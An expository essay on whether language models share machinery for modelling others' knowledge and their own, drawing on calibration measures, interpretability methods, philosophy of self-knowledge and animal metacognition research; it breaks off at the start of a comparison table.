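# Do language models use the same machinery to model others' knowledge and their own?

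## What it means for self-knowledge and knowledge of others to share machinery

People keep track of what others know and judge what they themselves know. Philosophers and psychologists disagree over whether one mechanism does both. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce both kinds of judgement. Researchers now ask whether one mechanism produces both in these models, whose inner workings they can record and alter directly.

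The best-known test of the ability to track other minds is the Sally-Anne task, which the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. A child watches a doll, Sally, put a marble in her basket and leave. While Sally is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally will act on her belief, which is now false. Most children under four point to the box, where they know the marble is. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and passing it requires separate records of where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

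*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can judge its own knowledge by having it evaluate its own answers. In one example, the researchers ask a model who the first president of the United States was, and it answers "George Washington". They then show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true". A probability of 0.95 amounts to 95% confidence that the answer is true.

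Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe theory of mind, or mindreading, as the ability to reason about others' mental states, which include beliefs, knowledge and intentions. Metacognition means monitoring or judging one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), also includes regulating one's thinking, such as changing strategy after noticing that the current one is failing, but the dispute about shared machinery is mostly about monitoring. Liu and colleagues found that research on models doesn't use the word "metacognition" consistently. Some papers apply it to any system that reflects on and revises its output. That definition is too broad here, because a model can correct its own draft without judging its own knowledge, just as it can correct somebody else's.

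### Measuring confidence

A model has good calibration when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of all the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues and which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still gives as the figure that most publications report. To compute it, one sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

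ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) × |accuracy(Bᵢ) − confidence(Bᵢ)|

Here |Bᵢ| is the number of answers in bin i. Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives the other ten with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gap is 0.20 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

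A model can have a low ECE and very little self-knowledge. Thirteen of those twenty answers were right, so a model that gave every answer 65% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The model with two levels of confidence scores about 0.55, while the model that gives every answer 65% confidence scores 0.50 despite being better calibrated.

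AUROC is generally more informative than calibration for questions about machinery, because an outsider can often fix a model's calibration without adding any self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment to how sharply the models' probabilities peaked largely fixed this on three tests.

The same 2022 work introduced two measures. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct, as in the Washington example. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer is proposed. To train it, the researchers drew thirty answers from a model to each of many trivia questions. If twenty were right, the training data held twenty copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't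 know". They added an extra output to the model to estimate P(IK) and fine-tuned the whole model on these labels. Their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions held back from training, but only 0.61 on a story-completion test after training on trivia alone. The models are long out of date, but the contrast between the measures is still useful. P(True) concerns a fact about the world, and one could ask for it about anybody's answer. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own words from text that a third party supplied. P(IK), by contrast, is meant to concern this model in particular.

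### Stored knowledge and scene knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Only the prompt differed, so a score for "I know" can reflect either stored knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from training, or information in the prompt.

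Other experiments use "self-knowledge" in yet another sense. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, had models play a text game that opens with "you" and several other characters in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Characters put objects into the containers, move them, and come and go. At the end, one character must say what a certain container holds, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. The player may ask a character for information, give a character information, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and passing loses none.

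In the "self knowledge" condition, the player must answer. The player should pass if they were in the room for the final placement, but ask the teammate if they left while others stayed behind, because their information may be out of date. In a parallel condition, the teammate must answer, and the player should tell the teammate what the container holds only if the teammate missed a switch.

This is scene knowledge: what a character, including "you", has or has not seen in a described situation. A model that tracks this well need not be good at judging which trivia it knows, or the reverse. For example, it could lose track of who was in the room and still have an excellent sense of which state capitals it can recall. In the game, "you" is one more character in a text, and a model could use the same process to track what "you" and the teammate have seen. Shared machinery there would be less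 surprising than shared machinery for Sally's belief about the marble and the model's own confidence about rodeo halls of fame.

### Looking inside a model

Test scores alone rarely show how a model arrived at its answers, so much of the evidence comes from inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for studying this. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each of the model's many layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. For instance, when a model completes "Sally will look in the", an attention head could carry forward information from the earlier sentence that mentions the basket.

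A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. To look for a trace of Sally's ignorance, they might record activations from many stories, half of which have the character see the object move, and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain the information. Even that conclusion needs a control, because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with a probe trained on random labels.

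A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later step using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count with high accuracy from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but altering those parts no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, altering them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats probing as a source of hypotheses that interventions then have to confirm.

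Patching is one such intervention. Researchers run a model on a story in which Sally sees the marble move and on a matching story in which she does not. They copy one component's activations from the first run into the second and check whether the answer changes from basket to box. If it does, that component causally affects the answer. Steering adds a chosen direction v to an activation h as the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Researchers often find v by subtracting the average activation in one kind of case from the average in another, for example questions the model can answer from questions it cannot.

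Neither tool is conclusive by itself. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may disturb several features at once, or may work through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use. A null result is also weak evidence, because models often hold the same information in more than one place, and removing one copy may change nothing even when the model relies on that information.

### Evidence, computation and representation

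The claim that two abilities share machinery can mean that they share evidence, a computation, or an internal representation. None of these implies the others.

An onlooker judges whether Sally knows where the marble is from evidence about what she could see. To predict whether a model will get a trivia question right, an onlooker can use the question's obscurity and the model's record on similar questions. The model may have no better evidence about itself. Self-other parity is the claim that we know our own minds by the same means as we know other people's. The opposing view is that we have privileged access, meaning information about our own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. The obvious test is to compare how well the model and such an observer predict the model's correctness. The most important questions for this test are the disagreement subset, which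 one of two models gets right and the other gets wrong, because a general sense of difficulty can't predict which model will be right.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with two models of equal size but different training data. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The scores carried some information about the particular model, though the gaps were small. The gaps don't show privileged access, because each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, and an outsider could have studied the same record. So the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. B predicted its own successes better than A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but both models predicted A's successes equally well, with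 an AUROC of 0.86. If the models had privileged access, we would expect each to have an advantage in predicting its own successes, but only B did.

A computation is the procedure that leads from evidence to a verdict. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them in the same way, since a lookup table and a multiplication algorithm can return the same products. Similarly, a single model could be right about what a character like Sally believes and right about itself by unrelated procedures. High scores on both tests would therefore not show a shared computation, and a correlation between the scores across many models would show little more, since stronger models tend to do better at most things. Stronger evidence would be a set of attention heads whose disruption impairs both the model's answers about Sally and its estimates of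 its own accuracy, but not its performance on other tasks of similar difficulty. Even a shared computation could use different evidence in the two cases, such as a character's line of sight when judging Sally and an internal signal of how readily an answer came when the model judges itself.

Self-knowledge and knowledge of others might share a representation, meaning that the same pattern of activations stands for "does not know" whether Sally or the model is the one who doesn't know. If so, a probe trained only on stories about characters should pick out the trivia questions that the model cannot answer, and steering along the probe's direction should shift the model's verdicts about both the characters and itself. The choice of control matters because the pattern might stand for something broader than ignorance. Debbie Zaitchik's 1990 false-photograph story, recounted in The Transmitter's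 *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, provides one control. Sally takes a Polaroid of a ball in a brown basket, Anne moves the ball to a green box, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, as Sally's belief was, but it is not a mental state. If a direction in a model's activations responds as strongly to outdated photographs as to false beliefs, calling it a representation of what agents know would be an overstatement.

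Three positions on how mindreading and metacognition are related give different answers to these questions. The first, one of four accounts that philosophers distinguish, is that we know our own minds by applying to ourselves the methods we use to understand others. Its main rival holds that self-monitoring draws on evidence that no observer has. The third position is that both abilities rely on machinery that is not specific to minds. One example is divergence detection, which registers that a representation, whether a belief or a photograph, no longer matches the world.

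## The view that we know our own minds by the means we use on others

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. According to Alex Byrne's review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ryle held that we can learn what other people think by hearing them speak, and what we ourselves think by being aware of our silent speech. His view therefore doesn't require people to watch their own behaviour to learn that they are thinking about the weather.

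In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) developed a similar idea into a theory of mental machinery. The theory concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or deciding to leave.

### Four accounts

Suppose Anna thinks the library is closed, while Ben thinks it is open. Carruthers compares four accounts of how Anna could know her own belief and Ben's.

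On the two-mechanism account, Anna uses one mechanism to infer Ben's belief from what he says and does, and an independent monitoring mechanism to detect her own. Nichols and Stich (2004) defend a view of this kind in *Reading One's Own Mind*. If they are right, brain damage could destroy either ability and spare the other. On a rival account, a single mechanism attributes beliefs to both Anna and Ben, but it receives information about Ben through her senses and about Anna through an inner channel. Damage to this mechanism would impair both abilities, while damage to the inner channel would impair only self-knowledge.

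In the other accounts, one ability comes first. Alvin Goldman holds that it is metacognition. On his view, Anna imagines being in Ben's position, notices by introspection what she would then believe, and attributes that belief to him. Without introspection she could know neither her own mind nor Ben's, but she could lose the ability to imagine his position and still know her own mind. Carruthers holds that mindreading comes first and that Anna has no introspective access to her beliefs. On his view, she interprets herself with the same faculty she uses to interpret other people. Damage to that faculty should impair both abilities, so Carruthers also examines claims that autism and schizophrenia can impair one without the other. He also argues that the evidence doesn't support the evolutionary predictions of the three accounts that include introspection. That dispute involves experiments on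 whether monkeys monitor their own uncertainty.

### From inner speech to "I believe"

Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) develops this view into the interpretive sensory-access theory. Suppose a colleague asks Anna whether university fees should rise, and the sentence "No, they're too high already" runs through her head. Because she is attending to the sentence, her brain makes it available to many systems at once, including the mindreading system, which receives it much as it would receive a sentence spoken by Ben. The mindreading system can also draw on the question, the setting and what Anna has recently said and done. It interprets all this and produces the judgment that Anna opposes higher fees. The process is fast and unconscious, so it seems to her that she simply knows.

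The mindreading system receives only the sensory traces of a belief, not the belief itself. It has the same limited access to decisions. If Anna silently tells herself "I'll take the bus", that sentence is evidence of a decision, and the mindreading system has to interpret it.

One reply to Carruthers (2011), *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, questions whether inner speech could be evidence of belief without some other access to one's beliefs. To treat the sentence about fees as a sign of what she believes, Anna seems to need a reason to think that her silent sentences usually match her beliefs, and it is hard to see how she could have checked that by interpretation alone. But Anna learns what Ben believes from what he says, without ever inspecting his beliefs directly. The objection therefore threatens knowledge of other people too, unless Anna first learns how speech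 relates to belief in her own case and then generalises to Ben. This explanation is close to the metacognition-first account, so the objection partly assumes what is in dispute.

Carruthers makes an exception for sensory states, such as seeing a face or picturing one. To interpret Ben's smile, Anna's mindreading system must receive a visual representation of it. Carruthers argues that if the system also has the concept of seeing, it needs no evidence about her behaviour or circumstances to conclude that she sees someone smiling. Byrne thinks this underplays a difficulty. The system uncontroversially receives information about the world, for instance that there is a red tomato nearby, but that Anna sees the tomato is a further fact, since she might instead be feeling it in her hand. Carruthers answers that visual content has properties that mark it as visual.

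Some critics would drop the exception. Their argument goes back to a 1956 work by Wilfrid Sellars, which Nichols and Stich name as the philosophical attack on the idea of special access. Sellars imagined ancestors who could discuss public objects and behaviour but had no words for inner states. One of them, Jones, explains what people do by supposing that they have thoughts, which he models on spoken sentences. He later supposes that they also have sensory impressions, to explain why something can look red to a person when nothing red is there. Jones's companions then learn to apply the whole theory to themselves. On this view, "I seem to see red" depends on a learned theory just as "I believe it is raining" does, so both involve interpretation.

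Langland-Hassan (2009, *Metacognition without introspection*) reaches a similar conclusion from Carruthers's own description of the mindreading system. Langland-Hassan thinks this system could identify a person's own perceptions without a distinct introspective mode of access. If these critics are right, self-knowledge and knowledge of others are even more alike than Carruthers supposed, and his claim about beliefs and decisions would be unaffected.

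### Errors about oneself

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from confabulation, in which people sincerely report thoughts or motives that they did not have. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe the classic experiments in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

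In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight cues of this kind, memorising the pairs raised the share of intended answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

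If parity holds, people should make the same mistakes about others as they make about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe an example from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Participants insisted that the other witnesses had not influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to a new group, its members predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to anyone, themselves included. Being in the situation gave the participants no better insight than the new group had. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge, however, that both groups may have had a motive for the error, because people don't like to think that something so trivial decides whether they help.

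These experiments also concern the causes of behaviour, which people might not know even if they had a perfect view of their own beliefs. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could know that she judged the right-most pair the best without knowing what led her to that judgement.

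Split-brain patients provide evidence closer to what Carruthers needs. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains, so a word shown to one half may never reach the other. In a test reported by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, experimenters flashed the instruction "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up to leave and, when asked where he was going, said he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no access to the instruction. He attributed to himself an intention that fitted his behaviour, as an onlooker might have done, and he did not seem to be guessing. A defender of introspection could reply that the surgery had severed the inner channel and left him with only interpretation. He may also have formed the intention when he noticed himself getting up, in which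 case his report was true.

Neither reply applies to people whose brains are intact. Carruthers describes experiments in which students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write essays in favour of one. Some believe that they had little choice, while others sign a form stating that they wrote freely. Only the second group later reports weaker opposition, or even support, on a questionnaire, although the two groups' essays typically argue equally well. Carruthers proposes that the mindreading system interprets the free writers as having chosen to do something bad, which makes them feel bad. He thinks they then try out possible answers to the questionnaire and pick the one that feels right, which is the one that makes the essay seem less bad. In versions where the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students play down its importance and then report as much opposition as before.

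Carruthers argues that people with direct access to their opposition would notice that they were lying, and would feel worse. Nichols, Stich and Goldman can answer that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes introspect. Carruthers points out that they then have to explain when people do each, and introspection ought to work when someone is asked directly about an ordinary belief.

The weakest step is the assumption that the students had not changed their minds. Carruthers notes that their attitudes don't shift unless they can express them, and he sees no plausible way for a question to produce a new belief. But people often settle on an opinion while answering a question, and wanting to feel better could affect which opinion they settle on. If that happened here, the students' introspective reports of their new belief would have been correct.

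### Gopnik's argument from childhood

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued from studies of children that we know our own minds in the same way we know others'. In one common test, a child guesses that a sweet box contains sweets, opens it and finds pencils. Many three-year-olds then say they thought all along that it held pencils. They also expect another child who hasn't looked inside to think it holds pencils. In *How we know our minds*, Gopnik (1993) attributed both errors to a failure to understand, until about the age of four, that a mind represents the world and can get it wrong. Once children understand this, they apply it to themselves as well as to others. On this view, an adult's sense of knowing her own mind directly is an illusion that comes with expertise, much as a chess master seems simply to see that a position is lost.

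However, both questions require the concept of a false belief, so a child who lacked it would fail both even with perfect access to her current beliefs. The question about herself also tests memory, because it concerns a belief she has already given up. Carruthers concludes that evidence from childhood cannot settle the dispute among the four accounts.

The timing of the two abilities might still be informative, but the findings are mixed. Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled many false-belief studies in 2001 and found no difference in how children did on questions about themselves and about others, which is some evidence against the view that self-knowledge comes first. But Harris, Yang and Cui found in 2017 that two- and three-year-olds are more likely to say that they don't know something than to say that someone else doesn't. This may be early self-knowledge, or only reflect how often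 adults ask small children questions they can't answer.

### Why self-knowledge is usually accurate

One objection is that people are often right about what they think and feel that they know it directly. Carruthers replies that accuracy shows only that the method is reliable. Vision is generally reliable too, yet philosophers have often been sceptical about what we learn from it. People also have more evidence about themselves than others have about them. Anna, unlike Ben, hears her own inner speech and has been present for everything she has done. More evidence does not always bring more accuracy, but it can explain why people often know themselves better than others do.

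Carruthers denies that we have a special method for knowing our own minds but accepts that we have some special evidence, since inner speech gives Anna a degree of privileged access. Byrne similarly points out that a person could rely on interpretation and still be much more likely to be right about herself than about anyone else.

To explain why self-knowledge feels direct, Carruthers proposes that the mindreading system has two built-in rules: if someone thinks they are in a mental state, they are in it, and if they think they are not, they are not. Anna may wonder whether Ben is joking or lying when he says something ambiguous. But the rules leave no room for such doubts when she interprets her own inner speech, so she accepts her first interpretation and never notices that she made one.

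### A version for language models

The training of language models suggests a similar account of their self-knowledge, though confabulation in people is not evidence about models. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and it predicts better if it keeps track of who is writing. A sentence that begins "In my first week of medical school, I learned that" will probably continue differently from one that begins "In thirty years as a surgeon, I have found that". In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that models trained this way can infer a writer's beliefs and goals and use them to predict what comes next.

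Developers then train the model to continue conversations in the role of a helpful AI assistant. When a user asks whether the assistant knows the plot of an obscure novel, the model could estimate what such an assistant would know, just as it could estimate what a librarian in a story would know. Its answer might well be right, because a model can learn from its training text that AI assistants know a lot about famous novels and little about yesterday's news. But this is knowledge about a kind of character, which anyone who had read the same text could have.

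A model could also interpret evidence specifically about itself, which is closer to what Carruthers describes. If it has just got two questions about Portuguese poetry wrong, it can read those answers in the conversation and lower its estimate of what "the assistant" knows. Any reasoning it writes out before answering could serve as inner speech. An outsider with the transcript can read that reasoning too, whereas Ben cannot hear Anna's inner speech. Parity therefore makes a stricter prediction for models than for people, as long as the model judges itself only from the text and general knowledge, not from activations that the outsider can't see.

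This view predicts that a model will have no advantage over an informed outsider in judging what it knows. The outsider could be a second model of equal ability, given the same questions, the same transcript and the same record of the first model's past successes and failures. The disagreement subset is again the hardest test. An advantage that survived these controls would count against this view. Finding no advantage would be weaker evidence for it, because a model could have private information about its knowledge and fail to use it. The results of Kadavath and colleagues' early comparison of two models are too mixed to settle the question.

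Parity also predicts that a model's errors about itself will match its errors about others, as the errors of Latané and Darley's participants matched those of onlookers. Suppose a model estimates, for each of a thousand questions, whether it would answer correctly and whether another assistant with a similar record would. If it overrates the other assistant on minor French novelists, it should overrate itself on the same questions by about as much. If it had private evidence of its own gaps, it should correct only the estimate about itself. Errors are better evidence than correct estimates, because two different methods will agree wherever both are right. But even closely matching errors would not prove that the model was thinking about characters, since misjudging how hard the questions are would distort both estimates in the same way.

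## The view that self-monitoring has its own source of evidence

Anna can sit still for a minute and then tell Ben what she was thinking about, even though her behaviour didn't reveal it. Nichols and Stich argue that this rules out any theory on which people learn their own thoughts only by observing their own behaviour. The objection doesn't apply to Carruthers's theory, which also counts inner speech and mental images as evidence. But if the system that describes Anna's mind has access to her inner speech and mental images, perhaps it has access to her beliefs too.

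The view that self-monitoring has its own source of evidence has a strong form and a mixed form. In the strong form, which includes the two-mechanism account and Goldman's account, people detect their own states by a process that does not depend on mindreading. The mixed form is the account of a single mechanism with an inner channel.

### A dedicated monitor

Nichols and Stich picture the mind as containing a Belief Box and a Desire Box. A "box" is shorthand for a set of states that play the same causal role, wherever they are in the brain. If Anna believes that the library is closed, her Belief Box holds a representation with that content. A monitoring mechanism copies the representation, embeds the copy in the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result in the Belief Box. Anna now believes that she believes the library is closed. The same operation on her Desire Box yields beliefs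 about what she wants. The mechanism requires no knowledge of how minds work, and Nichols and Stich think it would be trivial to implement.

Nichols and Stich arrive at this design by asking what else the extra information about oneself could be. Gopnik had suggested that people might vaguely sense some of their inner activity, which she called "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich don't see how a buzz could tell someone that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. If the mindreading system could read the desire itself, it would have nothing to infer, so they leave that system out of the design.

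The monitor only detects Anna's states. To explain or predict her own behaviour, she has to reason about those states, using the same theory of mind that she applies to Ben. Nichols and Stich explain errors like those in the stockings experiment this way. They also cite a 1966 study in which Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a placebo and said it would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. These people tolerated stronger electric shocks, but most denied that what they had heard about the pill made any difference. They were wrong about a cause of their behaviour, which the monitor doesn't detect.

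The tuition-fee experiments are harder to explain this way, because the students seem to misreport an attitude. Nichols and Stich allow that the mindreading system can also produce beliefs of the form "I believe that p", and that these may conflict with the monitor's output. They don't say which would prevail, and this makes the theory hard to test, because an accurate report supports it and an inaccurate one can always be attributed to the mindreading system.

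The theory predicts that children should detect their own current states early, because Nichols and Stich hold that the monitor is innate and starts working long before the theory of mind is complete. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff had reported that children come to understand each kind of state in themselves and in others at about the same age: pretence and imagination before three, desire between three and four, and false belief after four. Nichols and Stich accept that such extensive parallels would seriously challenge their theory, but argue that they are largely illusory. Many of the questions about the self also tested memory, as the sweet-box question did, which a monitor of current states can't help with.

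### Introspection first

Goldman also thinks that people detect their own states without a theory, but he argues that they rely on this ability to understand everyone else. Suppose Ben's train leaves in five minutes and he is a fifteen-minute walk from the station. Anna imagines being in his position and lets her own decision-making run on these pretend facts. She notices by introspection that she has decided to take a taxi, and she attributes that decision to Ben. She doesn't need a theory of how people decide, because she can use her own mind as a model. To explain something Ben has already done, she imagines having different beliefs and desires until one set produces the same action.

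In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Goldman describes a simpler, automatic kind of simulation for emotions. Seeing a frightened face activates brain areas involved in the observer's own fear, and people with an impaired capacity for fear are also poor at recognising it in others. This is good evidence that people use their own emotional machinery to understand other people's emotions, but weaker evidence that they introspect the emotion first, since the brain activity could lead directly to a judgement about the other person.

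A harder problem is how Anna decides what to imagine about Ben. To pick out what is relevant, she must already know something about how situations affect people. Goldman accepts that theory guides this choice. If that theory is innate, or if people acquire it by watching others, introspection is no longer the foundation. His account therefore requires that people learn the theory from their own case. But then we would expect quick learners to begin predicting other people's actions much earlier, and children of very different general ability begin at about the same age.

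Goldman's account also implies that children should understand their own states before other people's. Birgit Lang and Josef Perner tested this in 2002 by triggering children's knee reflex and asking whether they had meant to move their leg. Children who answered correctly tended to pass false-belief tasks too, and they didn't master the reflex question any earlier. However, correct answers also correlated with the ability to hold back an impulsive response, so both tasks may have been hard because they required self-control.

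### One mechanism with private evidence

Frith and Happé (1999), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness*, accept that information about one's own mind may arrive by a different route from information about other minds, but argue that both kinds then need the same processing. A child who has found a pencil in a sweet tube must keep the fact "there is a pencil in the tube" separate from two descriptions of minds, "I thought there were sweets in the tube" and "John thinks there are sweets in the tube". Frith and Happé find it plausible that a single mechanism keeps descriptions of the world separate from descriptions of minds, whether one's own or someone else's.

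They take the format of these descriptions from Alan Leslie's work on pretence. It has four parts: an agent, an attitude, a thing in the world, and a proposition about that thing. A child who sees her mother talking into a banana represents that her mother (agent) pretends (attitude) of the banana (thing) that it is a telephone (proposition). If the agent is "I", the same format describes the child's own pretending. Without a marker for the agent, she would confuse her own beliefs with other people's, and without one for the attitude, she would confuse beliefs with wishes or pretence. Nichols and Stich's monitor has "I" and "believe" built in. On the mixed view, a general mechanism fills in both the agent and the attitude, and a private channel supplies some of its input when the agent is oneself.

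Frith and Happé proposed that autism impairs this mechanism, so that autistic people may know as little about their own minds as about others'. They mention people who suddenly adopt a suggestion they had rejected, without acknowledging the change, as if they had kept no record of whose opinion was whose. That behaviour has many possible explanations. Equal impairment also would not show that there is a private channel, since Carruthers predicts it too.

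In a commentary published with Carruthers's 2009 article, David Williams, Sophie Lind and Francesca Happé looked for evidence that would separate the two views. They agreed with him in rejecting two independent mechanisms and the view that introspection comes first, but thought that autism favoured one mechanism with two modes of access. Their reason is in the title, *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*. If Anna understands herself by mindreading, and has more evidence about herself than about Ben, it is puzzling that an impairment would affect her understanding of herself more than her understanding of him. Damage to both the shared mechanism and a private channel could explain this. But so could practice, because an autistic person may have worked out explicit rules for understanding other people and had less reason to do so for herself.

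### Monkeys that decline hard trials

Animals provide a different argument for separate mechanisms. Researchers dispute how much monkeys understand about other minds, but few credit them with anything like a grasp of false belief. If monkeys can still monitor their own uncertainty, self-monitoring doesn't seem to depend on mindreading.

In a typical experiment, a macaque has to classify patterns on a screen as dense or sparse. A right answer brings a reward, and a wrong one brings a time-out before the next trial. A third symbol lets the monkey skip the trial without a reward or a time-out. Monkeys make most of their errors near the boundary between dense and sparse. These are also the trials they skip, according to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (2012), which adapted the method for children.

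This result alone doesn't require any self-monitoring. A monkey could learn that middling patterns often lead to time-outs, and so could anyone else watching the screen. Memory tests are more informative. The psychologist Robert Hampton showed macaques a picture and, after a delay, had them pick it out from several others. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, which reviews this work before testing an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys generally did worse and declined more often after longer delays, but their accuracy stayed high when they had the option to decline. An observer could also see how long the delay was. But if monkeys do better when they choose to take the test than when they have to take it after the same delay, something about the state of their memory must be affecting the choice.

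Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that the monkeys are appraising risk. Faced with a hard choice, a monkey anticipates a time-out and finds the third symbol more attractive. To see how this works, suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the animal, a time-out costs c, and declining is worth 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering is the better choice when

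p − (1 − p)c > 0, or equivalently p > c / (1 + c).

This also makes sense of a difference between species. Capuchin monkeys did not make good use of the third symbol in the original task, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins were just less sensitive to risk. With two options, a guess is right half the time. If c is 0.5, the threshold is one third, so guessing is better than declining however hard the trial is. In 2016 Michael Beran and colleagues gave capuchins six options, which cut the chance of guessing correctly to about one in six, and the capuchins began to decline adaptively.

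The calculation doesn't explain how the monkey arrives at p. Carruthers and Williams answer that a monkey with a clear memory of the picture expects to succeed, and one without it doesn't. They argue that the monkey needs to have the memory but doesn't need to represent itself as having it. On their account, it can judge that a choice is risky without thinking "I am uncertain", which would be a thought about its own mind.

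People who do these tasks say that they decline because they feel unsure. Carruthers and Williams think people may come up with this interpretation afterwards. They cite their 2019 study with Toby Nicholson and others, in which people did a task modelled on the monkeys' and another in which they stated their confidence. The correlation between performance on the two was close to zero. This suggests that the monkeys' task doesn't measure what psychologists usually mean by metacognition in people, although noisy measurements can hide a real correlation.

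Part of the dispute is over what counts as metacognition. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a consensus that some species have a functional analogue of human metacognition. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, agrees with such researchers that simple learned associations don't explain the results, but distinguishes controlling thinking from representing it. A process can direct attention, for example, without representing attention. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) counts the monkeys' ability as "procedural" metacognition, in which an animal monitors its own cognitive activity without representing its mental states as mental states.

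Carruthers and his co-author later moved some way towards this position. They distinguished model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simple model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents some state of oneself without one. They still denied that declining hard trials shows either kind. But they accepted that a failed memory search produces a signal with the content *unknown*. They also accepted that animals decide how much mental effort to make using a signal of how heavily they are already engaged, and neither signal requires a concept of mind.

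The animal evidence therefore gives some support to the existence of private information about one's own memory, but much less to the existence of a mechanism that produces thoughts like "I believe that p". It also doesn't show that people's explicit judgements about themselves are independent of mindreading, because people may interpret this private information with the same system they use to understand others.

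### Traces of recall in a language model

A language model could have private evidence of a similar kind. Suppose a user asks when a minor composer was born. In the middle layers, the model may retrieve one year strongly, several years weakly, or nothing useful. Each outcome produces different activations, which later layers can read at the same token and at later ones. The transcript may show "1874" in every case, so an outsider who reads only the transcript can't tell a firm memory from a guess. Seeing the probability of each token as well would give them part of this evidence.

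Such a trace would not be a concept of the self. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones more than refusals. The model should then use the phrase as the monkey uses its third symbol, whenever its chance of being right falls below a threshold. It might do so very accurately without representing that there is something *it* doesn't know.

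The theories differ over how the trace is used. With a dedicated monitor, one component uses it to judge the model and plays no part in judging characters. With one mechanism and private evidence, a shared component represents who knows what, using the trace when the agent is the model and the story when the agent is Sally. A model that worked as Goldman describes would judge whether a librarian knows the composer's birth year by trying to recall it and then adjusting for how librarians differ from itself. The table compares each account's predictions with those of parity.

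| Account | Model compared with an outsider who has the same text | Probe trained on characters' ignorance, tested on the model's own gaps | Effects of damage |
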